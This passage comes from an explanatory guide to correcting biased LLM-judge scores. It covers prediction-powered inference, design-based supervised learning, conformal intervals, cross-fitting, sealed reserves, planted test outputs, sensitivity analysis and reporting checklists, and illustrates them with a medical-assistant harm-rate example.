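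To check the corrected test with real judges, Arawjo used 860 student essays on four topics whose average scores from trained raters were almost equal. Scores from a panel of six language models showed a highly significant difference between the topics (p = 0.0002). Arawjo then drew a graded sample of 30 essays per topic 300 times. The corrected test was significant in 15 of the 300 draws (5.0%), which is the intended false-alarm rate.

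This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than it looks. Arawjo writes that the raw scores would have misled a researcher every time, but those scores are the same in all 300 draws, so they amount to one false finding. The 5.0% is uncertain, with an interval of roughly 3 to 8%, and Arawjo notes that the topics were close to equal but not exactly equal. In these draws the judges typically agreed with the raters at a weighted kappa of 0.63, which researchers conventionally call substantial. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, false findings from raw judge scores were most common when agreement was even higher, at 0.80 to 0.90, probably because even a small bias is statistically significant when a judge has little random error.

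Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared PPI with *design-based supervised learning* (DSL) in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. DSL trains a model to predict the expert grade from the automated label and other features of the text. It then gives every text a corrected grade, using the doubly robust formula from the section on PPI. Cross-fitting ensures that a text's own expert grade doesn't influence its prediction. The analyst then uses the corrected grades in a regression as if experts had supplied them all.

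The benchmark used Amazon reviews, British newspaper articles, short biographies and German tweets. A fine-tuned BERT classifier and three language models (Phi-4, DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) each labelled every text. A regression related the label to four simple features, such as text length. The reference was this regression fitted with every true label. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues then hid most of the true labels and measured how far each method's coefficients were from the reference, repeating each setting 250 times.

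On average, PPI came closer to the reference than the visible expert labels alone at every sample size, and DSL came closer still at nearly all of them. But DSL was less dependable. On the newspaper articles, it did worse than both PPI and the expert labels alone at every sample size, and Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not find out why. An evaluator with a new dataset would not know in advance whether DSL would do better or worse than the other two methods.

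The experiments began at 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable with fewer. The calibration set in the running example is the same size, though its single harm rate is easier to estimate than the benchmark's five coefficients. The "expert" labels were also unusually clear-cut, such as whether an article came from The Guardian or The Sun. The benchmark measured the size of the errors but did not report coverage, so it does not show whether either method's intervals are wide enough.

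### Averages, single answers and whole distributions

A method that estimates an average well may be useless for other purposes. Morandi separates three criteria: whether corrected scores have the right average, whether they are right for single outputs, and whether their whole distribution matches that of the reference grades. A corrector that gives every output the average grade meets the first criterion perfectly but fails the other two, because it scores good and bad answers the same and its scores have no spread.

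A scorer can also be accurate on single answers but wrong about the overall harm rate. For example, the program from the first section that never flags anything classifies slightly more answers correctly than the judge does, but its estimate of the harm rate is zero.

When grades are yes or no, the average determines the whole distribution, so the third criterion adds nothing to the first. It matters for scores from 1 to 5. An assistant whose answers all earn a 3 has the same average as one whose answers are half 1s and half 5s, but only the second gives terrible advice. An evaluator who cares about the worst answers should make the share of 1s a separate target quantity and correct its estimate directly.

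The best method can depend on the criterion, even on the same data. With 100 graded answers, Morandi's neural network had smaller errors on individual answers than the straight-line correction, but the correction matched the distribution better.

Intervals for single answers need a separate test too. *Conformal prediction* uses the judge's errors on a calibration set to build a range that should contain the expert grade of a new output a chosen share of the time. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the coverage of such ranges rose to the 90% target as the calibration set grew. The ranges keep some width however large the calibration set is, because the judge still makes errors on single answers. Evaluators can use a wide range to identify an answer that needs a human reader, but they can learn little from it about the uncertainty of the average.

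### When the same grades must fit and test the model

Testing the combined estimate against expert grades uses grades that could otherwise make the estimate more precise. If the evaluator in the running example holds back 50 of the 200 grades, the standard error of the PPI estimate rises from 1.8 to about 2.0 points. The 50 held-back grades would include about five harmful answers, and an estimate based on them alone would have a standard error of 4.2 points, so the test is much less precise than the estimate it is meant to check.

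Cross-fitting, introduced earlier as a way to choose the weight λ, also lets the evaluator use every grade for testing without testing a model on grades used to fit it. The evaluator divides the 200 grades into five groups of 40 and fits the model five times, each time leaving out one group and testing the model on that group.

But cross-fitting does not protect against repeated attempts. If an evaluator tries ten models and keeps the one with the best cross-fitted score, that score overstates how good the model is, because the choice was partly luck. Arawjo warns that even adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at its disagreements with the experts counts as tuning, and so leads to the double-dipping described earlier.

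A *sealed reserve* guards against this. Before the analysis begins, someone other than the analysts draws a random set of answers, has experts grade them, and withholds the grades until the analysts have fixed every choice. The reserve is a clean test only once, because an analyst who changes the model after a poor result is starting to fit it to the reserve. If the evaluator commits in advance to keeping the analysis the same whatever the test shows, the reserve can then be added to the calibration set for the final estimate.

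If the judge matches all of 30 expert grades, PPI has no errors to correct and treats the judge as perfect, but by the rule of three, 30 matches are compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. Until the software handles this case, Arawjo suggests adding two invented graded items for each system or condition, one with a judge error in each direction. The estimated bias stays at zero, but the interval now allows for judge errors.

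*Planted outputs* can supply some tests without using expert grades. The evaluator takes acceptable medical answers and introduces an error, for example by multiplying a dose by ten, so the correct grade is already known. If the judge flags only 30 of 60 such answers, its sensitivity for wrong doses is around 50%, and the 80% measured on the calibration set does not apply to them. Planting a few of these answers in the clinicians' queue also shows how often the clinicians miss them, which no comparison with their own grades could reveal.

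Planted outputs can test the whole analysis at once. Suppose the evaluator adds 500 harmful answers to the pool of 10,000 and the judge flags 400 of them. If the original harm rate was 10.4%, it rises to 14.7%. PPI with the old clinician grades would rise only to about 11.7%, because those grades were sampled before the harmful answers were added. The test would therefore expose an evaluator who keeps using an old calibration set. With a fresh random sample from the enlarged pool, the estimate should be close to 14.7%.

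The evaluator has to remove the planted answers before computing the estimate. These answers show only how the judge handles similar ones, and the judge may detect artificial errors by their style.

### How little a few tests can prove

Suppose a health service eventually pays for enough grades to establish the true harm rate in all 20 cells, and finds that 17 of the 20 intervals contain it. That is only 85%, but it is compatible with a sound method. If the true coverage is 95% and the intervals are independent, there is about a 7.5% chance that 17 or fewer will contain the true rate.

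A bad method can also pass, since a method with a true coverage of only 80% will still have at least 18 of its 20 intervals contain the truth about 21% of the time. An evaluator who rejects a method only when 16 or fewer intervals contain the truth will wrongly reject a sound one less than 2% of the time, but will catch a method with a true coverage of 85% only about 35% of the time. Intervals from a hierarchical model provide even less evidence because they share an estimate of the common average and so tend to fail together.

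Simulation gives much more precise answers. With 1,000 repetitions, a measured coverage of 95% is accurate to about 1.4 points either way. But if all the repetitions use one fully graded dataset and one judge, this precision applies only to that dataset and that judge. The evaluator would usually learn more from repeating the experiment on a second dataset than from another 1,000 draws from the first. For the same reason it helps to test a method, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues did with Maven, on both simulated data, whose true values are known, and real data, which contain errors that nobody thought to simulate.

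### How large a shift would reverse the conclusion

Passing these checks cannot rule out every error, so the evaluator should also work out how large an undetected error would have to be to change the decision. This is called a *sensitivity analysis* and is unrelated to the judge's sensitivity.

The regulator from the earlier section wants the harm rate to be at most 12% and will delay the assistant if the probability of exceeding that limit is above 25%. The PPI estimate of 10.4% gives a probability of 19%, so the regulator releases the assistant. But the judge might miss more harm in the pool than it did in the calibration set, perhaps because the developers updated the assistant after the clinicians had finished grading. The table shows what would happen at several harm rates among unflagged answers.

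| Harm rate among unflagged answers | Estimated harm rate overall | Probability that it exceeds 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (as in the calibration set) | 10.4% | 19% |
| 2.9% | 10.8% | 25% |
| 4.3% | 12.0% | 50% |
| 6.0% | 13.4% | 78% |

An increase from 2.4% to 2.9% is enough to reverse the decision. That is about one more harmful answer for every 230 that the judge passes. With 200 grades, no check in this section could detect a change that small. The regulator may still release the assistant, but only if it has good reason to believe that the graded answers represent the current ones.

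Comparisons between systems can be just as fragile. Suppose the judge flags 18% of one assistant's answers and 15% of another's, and the evaluator applies the same Rogan-Gladen correction to both. The second assistant then appears 4.3 points safer. But if the judge's false-alarm rate were 3.4 points lower for the second assistant, the two would be equally harmful. Fiedler found that specificity differed by 16 points between two models in one subject, so a 3.4-point difference is quite plausible. In such cases, he advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the estimator with the most favourable result.

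Both Fiedler and Arawjo provide reporting checklists. Combined with the checks above, they suggest that a report should state:

- the target quantity, and whose judgement defines it;
- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings;
- how the evaluator chose outputs for grading, with the selection probabilities;
- how many grades there are for each system, who gave them, and how the evaluator resolved disagreements;
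- whether anyone used the same grades to tune the judge;
- the expert-only, judge-only and combined estimates, with the method behind the combined one and the sources of uncertainty in its interval;
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals, and J and ΔJ where the report compares systems;
- every check that the evaluator ran, including those that the model failed;
- the smallest shift in the judge's errors that would reverse the conclusion.
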